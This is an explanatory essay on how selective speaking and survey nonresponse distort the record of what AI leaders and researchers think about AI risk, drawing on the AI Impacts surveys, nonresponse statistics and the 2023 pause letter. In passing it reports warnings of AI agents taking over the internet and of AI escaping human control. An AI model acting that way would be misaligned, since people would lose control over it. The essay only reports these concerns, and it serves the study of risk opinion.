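# Which AI leaders speak publicly about risk, and how that skews the record

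## How silence distorts a record of opinion

Much of what the public knows about the AI industry's view of its own dangers comes from people who signed a letter, answered a survey, testified before a legislature or gave an interview. These people are a small part of the industry, and they are not a random sample of it. If their level of worry about AI differs from that of the whole industry, the result is what statisticians call a selection effect, which could make the industry look more or less worried than it is.

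Public statements from two weeks in September 2026 illustrate the problem. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The same weekend, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026) reported that both men urged world leaders later that month to cooperate on governing AI.

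These headlines are evidence about two people, though a reader could reasonably conclude from them that the AI industry is alarmed. Inferring whether their colleagues and competitors share the alarm requires knowing why these two spoke and why so many others did not.

### Who counts as an AI leader

"AI leader" can mean a chief executive, a founder, a chief scientist or a senior researcher. Anyone studying what AI leaders think first has to define the target population, which is everyone whose views they want to know. That choice can change the answer even when nobody stays silent.

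For example, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press round-up, collected the positions of eight executives on a coordinated slowdown of AI development. Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported one in some form. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, and argued that each company should make sure its own models are safe. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the industry its chips, said that market forces were enough. The two Microsoft executives on the list fell in between. Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies controlling it, and Mustafa Suleyman shared the aim of safe development but objected to people treating Anthropic's Claude as if it were human.

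The share of AI leaders who favour slowing down depends on who is counted. Among the heads of the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), it is four out of five. If Nvidia and Microsoft are included, it is four out of eight, with two more in partial agreement.

The record also depends on how the question is worded, because a leader can oppose a coordinated slowdown without thinking AI is safe. Huang, for example, has called concerns about AI safety legitimate.

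All eight are also at or near the top of their companies. Finding out whether the people building the systems are afraid of them requires the views of senior technical staff, who are far more numerous and seldom appear in the news. Surveys of researchers only partly supply those views. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues, a group that includes academics with no role at any company and leaves out executives who do not publish.

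### The four filters

In a given target population, four filters affect whether a person's belief reaches the public record: entry (who becomes a leader), invitation (who is asked for their views), permission (who is free to speak) and choice (who decides to speak).

Selection starts with who enters the field. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, argues in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to join the field. In one collection of published predictions, the median researcher working on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks) expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that specialty. The group concedes that greater expertise might explain the gap. "Optimistic" here means only that people expect the technology soon. Someone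 who expects it soon may be more frightened of it than someone who thinks it is a century away, so it is unclear which way this selection skews opinions about danger.

Who gets a platform depends on who is invited, and a research scientist with strong views but no senior title does not get the invitations that chief executives do. Fortune (2023) reported that in May 2023, when warnings about chatbots were in the news, the White House invited the chief executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to meet Vice President Kamala Harris.

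Contracts, press offices and the fear of losing a job can keep employees from speaking publicly. Days before Amodei set out a plan for slowing down, two safety researchers said publicly that the threats AI might pose to humanity's existence were getting too little attention. ABC7 noted that both were former Anthropic employees. A current employee has more to lose by saying the same thing.

Some leaders stay silent about risk by choice. In June 2023, an interviewer on *Good Morning America* asked Tim Cook, then chief executive of Apple, about AI and extinction. Cook called for regulation but did not answer the question, according to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* As head of the company, he presumably needed nobody's permission to answer. Such reluctance is common enough that the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence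 declaration for experts to sign, gives the difficulty of voicing these concerns as a reason it exists.

Entry determines who becomes a leader, while invitation, permission and choice determine which leaders the public hears from. Entry causes no error in an estimate of what today's leaders believe, because the people it kept out are not leaders. It becomes a problem when someone treats leaders' opinions as a guide to what any well-informed person would think about AI.

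A person's response propensity, the probability that he or she answers, signs or speaks, depends on invitation, permission and choice. These factors can offset one another, so evidence that one has a strong effect does not show whether the record as a whole overstates or understates worry. In a hypothetical company where everyone is invited to speak, only 25% of the worried staff are free to accept, against 80% of the rest. Of those who are free, 80% of the worried staff speak, against 25% of the others. Both groups therefore speak at a rate of 20%, and the public gets an accurate picture of the staff. An observer who knew only about the restrictions would expect the record to understate worry, while one who knew only that the worried staff were more willing to speak would expect it to overstate worry.

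### When people say something other than what they believe

The filters distort a record by making the people in it unrepresentative. Even a representative record can mislead if some of the people in it don't say what they think. Commentators have accused AI executives of both overstating and understating their concern about risk.

Nvidia chief Huang has accused some executives of exaggerating the risk. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) describes a television interview in which he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0% and said of the executives who warn of catastrophe that "they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He suggested that they wanted relief from laws that already apply to them.

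Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, believes that the chief executive of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove the executive (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). If he is right, the executives' confident talk of rapid progress hides a good deal of private fear.

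Both claims are guesses about other people's motives. Huang admitted he didn't know what the motives were, and Russell presented his claim as a belief. Huang isn't neutral either. Nvidia's sales depend on companies continuing to build AI, so anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of Anthropic's interests should discount Huang's 0% for the same reason. If Russell's story is true, it also involves the entry filter. When investors would remove a chief executive for slowing down, the ones who stay will over time be people who don't want to slow down, and they may be sincere.

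Silence and insincerity are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Suppose a company has 1,000 senior staff, 300 of whom are worried about AI, and all 1,000 answer a questionnaire. If 100 of the worried staff say they are not, the result is 20% instead of 30%. Trying to reach more people would not have helped, because everyone answered, but a promise of anonymity might have.

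### The nonresponse formula

The effect of silence alone is easier to calculate, and survey statisticians have a formula for it. Suppose 300 of the same 1,000 senior staff are worried, but everyone who speaks is now honest. If 20% of the worried staff and 5% of the other 700 speak publicly, the public hears from 60 worried people and 35 others. Worried people then make up 63% of those who speak, though they are only 30% of the staff.

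The gap of 33 percentage points is nonresponse bias, the difference between the average view of those who answer and the average view of everyone. Bethlehem (2012), in *Using response probabilities for assessing representativity*, gives it as

bias ≈ Cov(ρ, Y) / ρ̄

Here *Y* is a person's opinion (1 for worried, 0 for not), ρ is that person's response propensity, and ρ̄ is the average propensity across the population. Cov(ρ, Y), the covariance of ρ and *Y*, measures how much they rise and fall together. It equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

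In the example, the average propensity is 95 out of 1,000, or 0.095, and the average opinion is 0.30. The product of ρ and *Y* is 0.20 for each of the 300 worried people and zero for everyone else, so it averages 0.06. The covariance is 0.06 − (0.095 × 0.30) = 0.0315. Dividing by 0.095 gives 0.33, which is the 33-point gap.

The same formula applies to a random sample in which some people refuse to answer and to a self-selected group, such as the signatories of an open letter. An earlier paper, *Selection Bias in Web Surveys* (Bethlehem 2010), distinguishes self-selection from under-coverage, in which some people have no chance to take part because, for instance, they lack internet access. For AI leaders, under-coverage corresponds to not being invited to speak, and self-selection to choosing whether to speak.

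Changing the two speaking rates while leaving the staff's opinions alone gives very different records:

| Worried staff who speak | Other staff who speak | Total speakers | Worried share of speakers | Error against the true 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 95 | 63% | +33 points |
| 5% | 20% | 155 | 10% | −20 points |
| 1% | 1% | 10 | 30% | none on average |
| 90% | 60% | 690 | 39% | +9 points |

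A low response rate does not bias the record if silence is unrelated to opinion. When both groups speak at 1%, for example, there is no bias. With only ten speakers, chance could easily move the figure by 15 points, but it is as likely to move it up as down. By contrast, the record is nine points off when 69% of the staff speak, even though that is a higher response rate than most polls get.

The rate doesn't show the direction of the error either. At 9.5%, the record in the table makes the staff look twice as worried as they are, and at 15.5% it makes them look a third as worried. If the two groups' opinions were swapped in either case, the error would reverse direction while the number of speakers stayed within the same low range. Critics of an open letter often point out that most employees did not sign it. That is a fair reason to doubt the letter's figures, but no reason to think the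 rest disagree.

Survey researchers took some time to absorb this. *Issues Facing the Field* (2008), a note by a large group of survey methodologists, observed that response rates are poor indicators of error, although the profession and the public had learned to treat them as signs of quality. The strongest evidence came from Groves and Peytcheva, who in 2008 compiled 59 studies that had measured nonresponse bias. According to the US National Academies, they found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the size of the bias. The National Academies point out that if the two had risen together in a straight line, survey organisations could have removed the bias by spending more on getting people to respond.

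This finding is consistent with the formula, even though the formula has the average propensity in the denominator. Bethlehem concludes that lower response rates lead to larger biases, but that conclusion holds the covariance fixed, and real surveys differ in their covariance as much as in their response rates.

A low response rate reliably raises the maximum possible error. Bethlehem calculated that a survey with a 60% response rate can be off by at most 0.8 standard deviations of the thing it measures. For a Dutch web survey that 170,000 out of 12.8 million adults filled in, the maximum was 8.6 standard deviations. These figures are upper limits, so the web survey was not necessarily less accurate.

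### Why a long list of names can still mislead

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows that a large record of opinion is not necessarily accurate. An open letter with thousands of signatures can deserve almost no more weight than a poll of a few hundred people, even though it seems more convincing.

Meng's starting point is close to Bethlehem's formula but uses who actually answered instead of each person's unknown probability of answering. That makes the result exact. The error of a sample average equals

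ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

In this expression *f* is the share of the population on record and σ is the standard deviation of opinion across the population. ρ is now the correlation between a person's opinion and whether that person is on record, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. Under random sampling it stays close to zero, typically around 1/√N for a population of *N* people, but nothing keeps it there when people select themselves.

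Meng estimated the correlation for the 2016 US presidential election from a large academic survey. It was about −0.005 for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump, so Trump voters were very slightly less likely than others to take part and report their vote. Even a correlation this small makes answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, only as accurate as those from a simple random sample of about 400.

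A random sample of *n* people has an expected squared error of about σ²/*n*. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's expression and solving for *n* gives *f* / ((1 − *f*) × ρ²). With *f* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.005, *n* is roughly 400.

In the same calculation for the 1,000 staff, the correlation between being worried and being on record is about 0.23 when 20% of the worried and 5% of the others speak publicly. Random sampling would typically produce a correlation of about 0.03 in a population that size. With 9.5% of the staff on record, the 95 public voices are about as informative as two people picked at random.

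The error in Meng's expression depends on the share of the population on record, not the number of names. If the correlation is the same in both, a thousand signatures from a workforce of 2,000 are far better evidence than a thousand from a workforce of 200,000. A large count also invites false confidence (in Meng's words, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves"), because the usual margin of error shrinks as names are added but the bias does not.

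Researchers later applied the method to surveys of Covid-19 vaccination in the United States and concluded that two very large surveys were much more biased than a small conventional poll. They also noted that a rise in the correlation does not necessarily mean that selection has worsened. A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), agreed on that point but objected that the framework does not account for survey errors other than sampling bias. Meng had stated part of this limit from the start. The identity applies only where the recorded answers can be trusted, so it can measure the error caused by silence but not the error caused by insincere answers.

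*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out that the correlation between speaking and holding a particular opinion cannot be calculated from the speakers' answers alone. Calculating it requires an outside benchmark. Election researchers have the vote count, and vaccination researchers had separate figures to check against. Researchers studying AI leaders have no such benchmark, because nobody has a count of what senior staff at AI companies privately believe.

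### Worst-case bounds

Even without a benchmark, researchers can draw some certain conclusions. Horowitz and Manski (1995) explain that when some people do not respond, researchers can rarely determine a single figure for the population without untestable assumptions, but can still find bounds on it. Worst-case bounds are the lowest and highest values the true figure could take if researchers assume nothing about the people who stayed silent.

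Of the 1,000 staff, 95 spoke, and 60 of them are worried. The true share of worried staff could be anywhere from 6% (60 out of 1,000), if none of the 905 who said nothing is worried, to 96.5% (965 out of 1,000), if all of them are. The width of this range, 90.5 percentage points, equals the share of staff who said nothing, so hearing from more people narrows it, whether or not they are worried.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, trace this reasoning to a 1989 paper by Manski and apply it to an election poll. In the summer of 2024, the *New York Times* and Siena College called more than 113,000 US voters and got answers from 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among those who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% chose Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. When Dominitz and Manski assumed that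 the pollsters knew nothing about the people who had not answered, the estimate of Trump's share became 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

Nobody believes a poll is that uninformative, and the exercise is meant to make people state their other assumptions. Dominitz and Manski show how adding assumptions narrows the range. About two-thirds of American voters identify with a party and split almost evenly between the two, so it may be reasonable to assume that between 30% and 70% of the voters who didn't respond preferred Trump. This assumption cuts the margin of error from 49.3 points to 19.7.

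We can make similar assumptions about the AI staff, though they are harder to defend. If between 10% and 50% of the silent staff are worried, the true share lies between 15% and 51%. If we assume only that the silent staff are no more likely to be worried than those who speak, the range is 6% to 63%. Both ranges are wide and contain the true share of 30%.

Dominitz and Manski also try a stronger assumption, that people who did not answer differ from those who did by at most ten points in a known direction. For the staff, that would mean the silent are as worried as the speakers or up to ten points less so. This narrows the range to between 54% and 63%, but that range is wrong. Only 240 of the 905 silent staff are worried, about 27%, so they differ from the speakers by nearly 37 points, a gap no one could have detected from the 95 public statements.

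Pollsters usually try to correct for nonresponse by weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily until the sample matches the population in age, sex or education. One could weight the signatories of an open letter the same way, so that each company counted in proportion to its staff. This would correct for one company's employees being freer to sign than another's. But it works only if the silent people within each company hold the same views as the colleagues who signed, and Dominitz and Manski note that weighting does not reduce the bias if one knows nothing about the silent.

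The bounds also depend on every public statement being sincere. If the 60 worried speakers might be exaggerating and the 35 calm ones might be hiding their fears, the share of the 1,000 staff who are worried could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

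## Surveys of AI researchers and the people who did not answer

Nobody keeps a list of the people who declined to sign an open letter. The organisers of a survey sent to named researchers have a list of everyone they asked, so they can check whether the people who did not answer differ from those who did. AI Impacts has done this for its surveys of AI researchers, which are the source of the widely reported figure that they see a 5% chance of human extinction from AI.

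### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2022 her team contacted about 4,300 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) answered. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues widened the pool to six publication venues and collected about 21,800 authors' names. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of the 18,459 addresses that worked, 2,778 (15%) yielded a response.

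In one set of questions, participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer to the version that most people received was 5%, and the mean was 16% because a minority gave very large numbers. In a separate question, every participant was asked to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, and 38% of participants gave it at least 10%.

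These answers date from October 2023. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace wrote that the 2024 results were "coming soon". Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a prediction market on the median answer in the next wave. In March 2026 its creator postponed the deadline because AI Impacts had still not published the results.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the participating AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Researchers may well have changed their minds in three years, but part of the difference could come from the wording, because the 2023 question concerned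 AI progress in general and did not offer stopping as an option. Part could also come from who answered each survey.

### Testing for bias

The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so the wording itself would not have drawn in people who wanted to say how worried they were. But the emails named the researchers running the survey and their institutions, and linked to earlier surveys, so a recipient who knew AI Impacts could still guess that the questions would cover risk.

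In 2022 Grace tried different logos and affiliations on the invitations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about AI. The response rate before reminders was 8% to 9% whichever logos she used, which AI Impacts takes as a sign that recognition matters little. That inference is weak, because a logo that attracted twenty worried people and put off twenty sceptics would change the answers without changing the response rate. Comparing the answers under each logo would be a better test.

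AI Impacts also paid participants $50 for a questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes. Payment should attract people who have nothing particular to say about AI, and so reduce the influence of those who answer because they care. After the 2022 wave, Grace (2023) doubted that this had worked, because payment did not seem to have raised the response rate much. In 2023 the team tested the effect of payment by offering $50 to one group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, and the team extended the offer to everyone.

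The pilot showed that payment brings in people who would otherwise not have answered, but not that it reduces bias. Testing that would require comparing the opinions of paid and unpaid respondents. If the unpaid respondents were more worried, worry was one of their reasons for taking part.

Critics have also suggested that sceptics start the survey, see the questions about extinction and give up. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts used these figures to calculate a worst case, in which the 5% who gave up were the least worried people in the sample and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the extinction question. The true median for everyone who started would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%, so people who quit halfway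 cannot have produced the headline figure.

That calculation leaves out people who opened the survey and closed it without answering. AI Impacts reports that about 15% of people who look at the questions do this. They can see three pages before they have to answer anything, and the third page mentions extinction. If all of them were unworried, the median for everyone who looked would be at about the 41st percentile of the recorded answers. On the question with five outcomes, 42% of participants gave the worst outcome less than 5%, so the headline median would fall slightly, to just below 5%. The roughly four in five recipients who never looked at the questions are a much larger unknown.

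The only evidence about people who did not answer is what the organisers can find publicly. After the 2016 survey, Grace's team compared the demographics of respondents with those of a random group of nonrespondents and found them not very different. In 2023 Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents in more detail. They recorded each person's gender, region, citation count, PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

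The largest gap was in industry, where researchers were only 61% as likely to answer as the average recipient, which implies a response rate of about 9%. Women were 66% as likely to answer, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. In the journal version of the paper, Grace and colleagues write that "most groups responded at similar rates", which understates these differences.

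Differences in response rate bias the result only if the groups also give different answers, and on the whole their answers were similar. Industry and academic respondents both gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave 10%, so their lower response rate probably makes the field look a little less worried than it is. Women expected extreme outcomes, good or bad, less often than men, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted. Giving the under-represented groups more weight would hardly change the median.

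Like weighting, this comparison misses disagreement within a group. If respondents in both industry and academia were more worried than colleagues who ignored the email, the two medians would still match, and both would be too high.

AI Impacts ran one check that relates more directly to opinion. It looked separately at respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who have thought so little about a subject are unlikely to answer a survey because it alarms them. These respondents also gave a median of 5%. Only about 10% of all respondents said the subject particularly interested them, which limits how many committed AI safety researchers the sample could contain.

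This is good evidence that activists did not produce the 5% figure, but much weaker evidence that missing sceptics did not affect it. Removing the most engaged people from the sample does not add the answers of those who saw the email, recognised the survey and deleted it.

Another common test compares early and late respondents. People who answer only after several reminders came close to not answering at all, so survey researchers often treat them as the best available stand-in for nonrespondents. If 45% of the people who answered immediately were worried, but only 35% of those who needed three reminders were, nonrespondents would probably be even less worried. The AI Impacts surveys are well suited to this test. In 2022 the response rate roughly doubled after reminders, so about half of the respondents needed prompting. In 2023 most recipients got four reminders in the eight days after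 the invitation.

Even a clear result would depend on the assumption that late respondents delay for the same reasons that nonrespondents never answer. But a person who answers the fourth reminder may have been busy, and no number of reminders will get an answer from someone who objects to the survey.

### How much selection it would take

The checks make a large bias less likely, but they don't measure how much bias remains. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, offered a figure in an online discussion of the 2023 results. Suppose that 40% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on catastrophe, which is close to what the survey found, and that researchers with this level of worry were three times as likely to answer as everyone else. The respondents would then include 40 worried researchers for every 60 others. Correcting for the difference in response rates gives 40 worried researchers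 for every 180 others, so the true share is 40 out of 220, or about 18%. If the overall response rate was 15%, then 33% of worried researchers answered and 11% of the rest did.

Christiano thought a threefold difference in response rates was implausibly large for an invitation that mentioned only progress in AI. The biggest demographic differences in response rates were around 1.5 to one, and he saw no reason for opinions about risk to matter more. With a ratio of 1.5, the true share of worried researchers would be 31% if they were more likely to respond than others, and 50% if they were less likely.

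The same method shows that the median of 5% is less secure than the 40%. On the question with five outcomes, 58% of participants gave the worst one at least a 5% chance. If they were about 1.4 times as likely to answer as other researchers, they would make up only half of the field, and any stronger selection would push the true median below 5%. A difference of 1.4 times is within the range Christiano considered reasonable. He rejected a threefold difference, but even that would leave nearly one researcher in five seeing at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The survey supports the claim that a substantial minority of researchers is seriously worried better than it supports any exact figure for the typical researcher.

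Without assumptions about the 85% who did not answer, the survey gives only a range for the share of people asked who are worried. The worried respondents are 40% of the 15% who answered, or 6% of everyone asked. If all the nonrespondents were worried too, the share would be 91%. The true figure is between 6% and 91%, but it would be 6% only if none of the 15,681 nonrespondents were worried.

### What the critics objected to

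One commenter in the same discussion would not conclude much about AI researchers in general from a survey with a 15% response rate. The commenter suspected that many researchers did not open the survey because they are unconcerned about AI risk, and noted that several leading medical journals require response rates above 60%. Grace replied that the invitation had not been that specific about the topic. She also asked where the commenter got the impression that the field is unconcerned, and why that impression should be less biased than a survey. The commenter had based it on conversations with two computer science professors.

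The commenter then suggested writing to fewer people and paying them more, for example $100 each. Grace said she had already tried $100 and that, if anything, the response rate had gone down.

If 40% of respondents are worried, a 60% response rate would narrow the possible share of worried people in the whole sample to between 24% and 64%, but a survey that falls short of that response rate could still err in either direction. The same objection applies more strongly to the professors' impressions, because nobody listed their acquaintances or knows which of them would rather not discuss the subject.

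Three critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had received the invitation, and their accounts give a better idea of why people stay silent. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to being asked in some to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey but later regretted it because its questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the email, as she generally does when people she doesn't know ask her to do extra work.

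Dietterich declined because of his views on the subject, which is the kind of refusal that causes nonresponse bias. Failing to answer because of a full inbox has no obvious connection with opinions about extinction. Mitchell suggested that full inboxes make the sample more junior, and the low response rate among highly cited researchers is consistent with that. However, Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was.

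Mitchell also criticised the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Reminders and payments cannot correct this kind of under-coverage.

The effect of the refusals depends on how many people share Dietterich's reasons. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take part a link where they could explain why. Twelve people used it, out of tens of thousands. Two of them said, among other things, that they wanted to avoid consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems. From this, AI Impacts thought it possible but unlikely that about 10% of nonrespondents stay away because of their opinions, and argued that even this would have a small effect.

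The size of the effect depends on the other 90% of nonrespondents. Ten percent of nonrespondents would be 8.5% of everyone contacted, compared with the 15% who answered. If none of these objectors is worried about catastrophe, and the remaining nonrespondents share the respondents' views, then a worried share of 40% among respondents corresponds to about 37% in the field, which is a small correction.

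Most of the remaining nonrespondents, though, never considered the invitation, and some of them would have objected if they had. Among those who did consider it, there were 8.5 objectors for every 15 respondents. If objectors are equally common among the people who were too busy to look, the true worried share is only about 26%. Twelve replies are far too few to show which of these figures is closer to the truth.

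Scientific American also reported that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement in which many people see AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Some researchers suspected that this had influenced the questions. Grace answered that views within AI Impacts vary more than people think, that she had written about the arguments against AI causing human extinction, and that at least one survey should ask researchers about that risk. Any effect of the funding would be on the choice and wording of questions, which can distort results even when everyone answers.

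### Wording and who answered

The best way to isolate the effect of wording is to randomly assign different versions of a question to people in the same sample. The groups are then alike on average, so a consistent difference between their answers must come from the wording.

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about extinction in two ways. The median estimate was 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similar, and 10% for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause it. The second scenario is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. The wording had a much larger effect on predictions about timing. Respondents asked about all tasks gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans by 2047, while those asked about all occupations put the date at 2116.

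Such effects make it harder to compare surveys. A University College London team led by O'Donovan asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" About 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the answers, concluded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers' concerns are far more immediate than talk of extinction suggests.

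The two surveys conflict less than their conclusions do, and their respondents gave similar answers when asked similar questions. A researcher can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. When AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, its respondents also put false information first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh.

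The University College London survey is no better protected against nonresponse bias. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4%, and criticises its organisers for not reporting any effort to reduce or measure the bias and for apparently excluding 20% of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is defending its own survey, but the low response rate matters regardless. Without assumptions about the people who did not answer, the share of all those invited who would have named existential risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%.

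For the smaller survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, of whom 111 (10%) responded. About 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, and 42% that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. Because the answers varied so much with the wording, a journalist could describe the profession as alarmed or divided depending on which figure they cited.

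Field's sample also had an obvious selection bias. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, but he also wrote to about 20 of his LinkedIn connections and to AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. The safety researchers were far more worried than anyone else but made up only about a tenth of the sample. If all of them agreed that researchers should be concerned, leaving them out would lower agreement from 78% to roughly 75%. For this statement, the wording affected the result more than including the safety researchers did.

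It is harder to put the same question to different groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which organisers asked people who chose to attend a discussion at Harvard a question adapted from the one about extinction in the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers. The Harvard question was worded slightly differently and came more than two years later, but these changes seem unlikely to explain a roughly tenfold difference. People who choose to attend a discussion of AI and extinction are probably much more worried than most.

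In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put the question with five outcomes to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (20%) answered. According to Grace and colleagues, the respondents' median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In both 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts got a median of 5% from researchers who had published at the same two conferences. The gap might be due to differences in who answered, the other questions in each survey, or the year. Medians of this kind can evidently more than double between surveys that look almost identical.

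| Survey | People asked | Answered | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Median 2% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | Chance of extinction or similar | Median 5% |
| University College London | roughly 100,000 | over 4,000 | 4% | Biggest worry about AI | 3% named existential risk |
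| Field, 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% | Should AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |

If similar people answer the AI Impacts survey each time, it tracks changes in opinion more reliably than it measures opinion in any one year. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, while the median estimate stayed at 5%. That steady median doesn't show that 5% is correct, because the same people could be missing every time.

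### Conference authors and company leaders

The AI Impacts surveys would leave out executives who do not publish, even if everyone invited had answered. Two-thirds of Field's respondents were academic researchers. Senior engineers at the frontier AI companies who had published could have been on the AI Impacts list, but they would have been in the industry group, which was the least likely to answer. That group also includes researchers at companies that do not build frontier models, so its 5% median cannot be taken as the view inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

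Some evidence suggests that the leaders of those companies expect faster AI progress than other experts do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected experts' forecasts of AI progress for the Forecasting Research Institute. The vast majority of the forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent. The leaders may know something that the panel did not, or people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to end up running an AI company. The leaders may also say more in public than they would in an anonymous questionnaire.

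## The March 2023 pause letter and why people signed it

In a questionnaire, a researcher can express alarm about one thing and little concern about another, but they can only sign an open letter or decline to. The best-known letter about AI is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that same month.

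The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included every major developer. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. Everyone who signed also put their name to demands for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI and public funding for safety research, and to rhetorical questions about propaganda, lost jobs and losing control of civilisation.

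### Gathering and checking the names

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Stuart Russell, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the institute had personally approached researchers and people in industry, and had hundreds of signatures weeks before publication. Its invitations therefore shaped the early part of the list. Once the letter was online, anyone could submit a name, so most later signatories volunteered.

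Someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters used the open form to add people who had not signed. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* lists Sam Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among the false signatories. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, told Gorrell for *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the institute had removed fake signatures in the names of Altman and Bill Gates and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then appeared again. The institute stopped displaying new signatures so that its checks could catch up.

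Aguirre said that the institute had verified all the top signatories, but that verifying the whole list "exceeds our capacity" (Carrier Management, 2023). The total number of signatures is also uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec put it at more than 50,000 within two months, while the institute's counter now stands at 31,810. Names that never passed verification may explain the difference.

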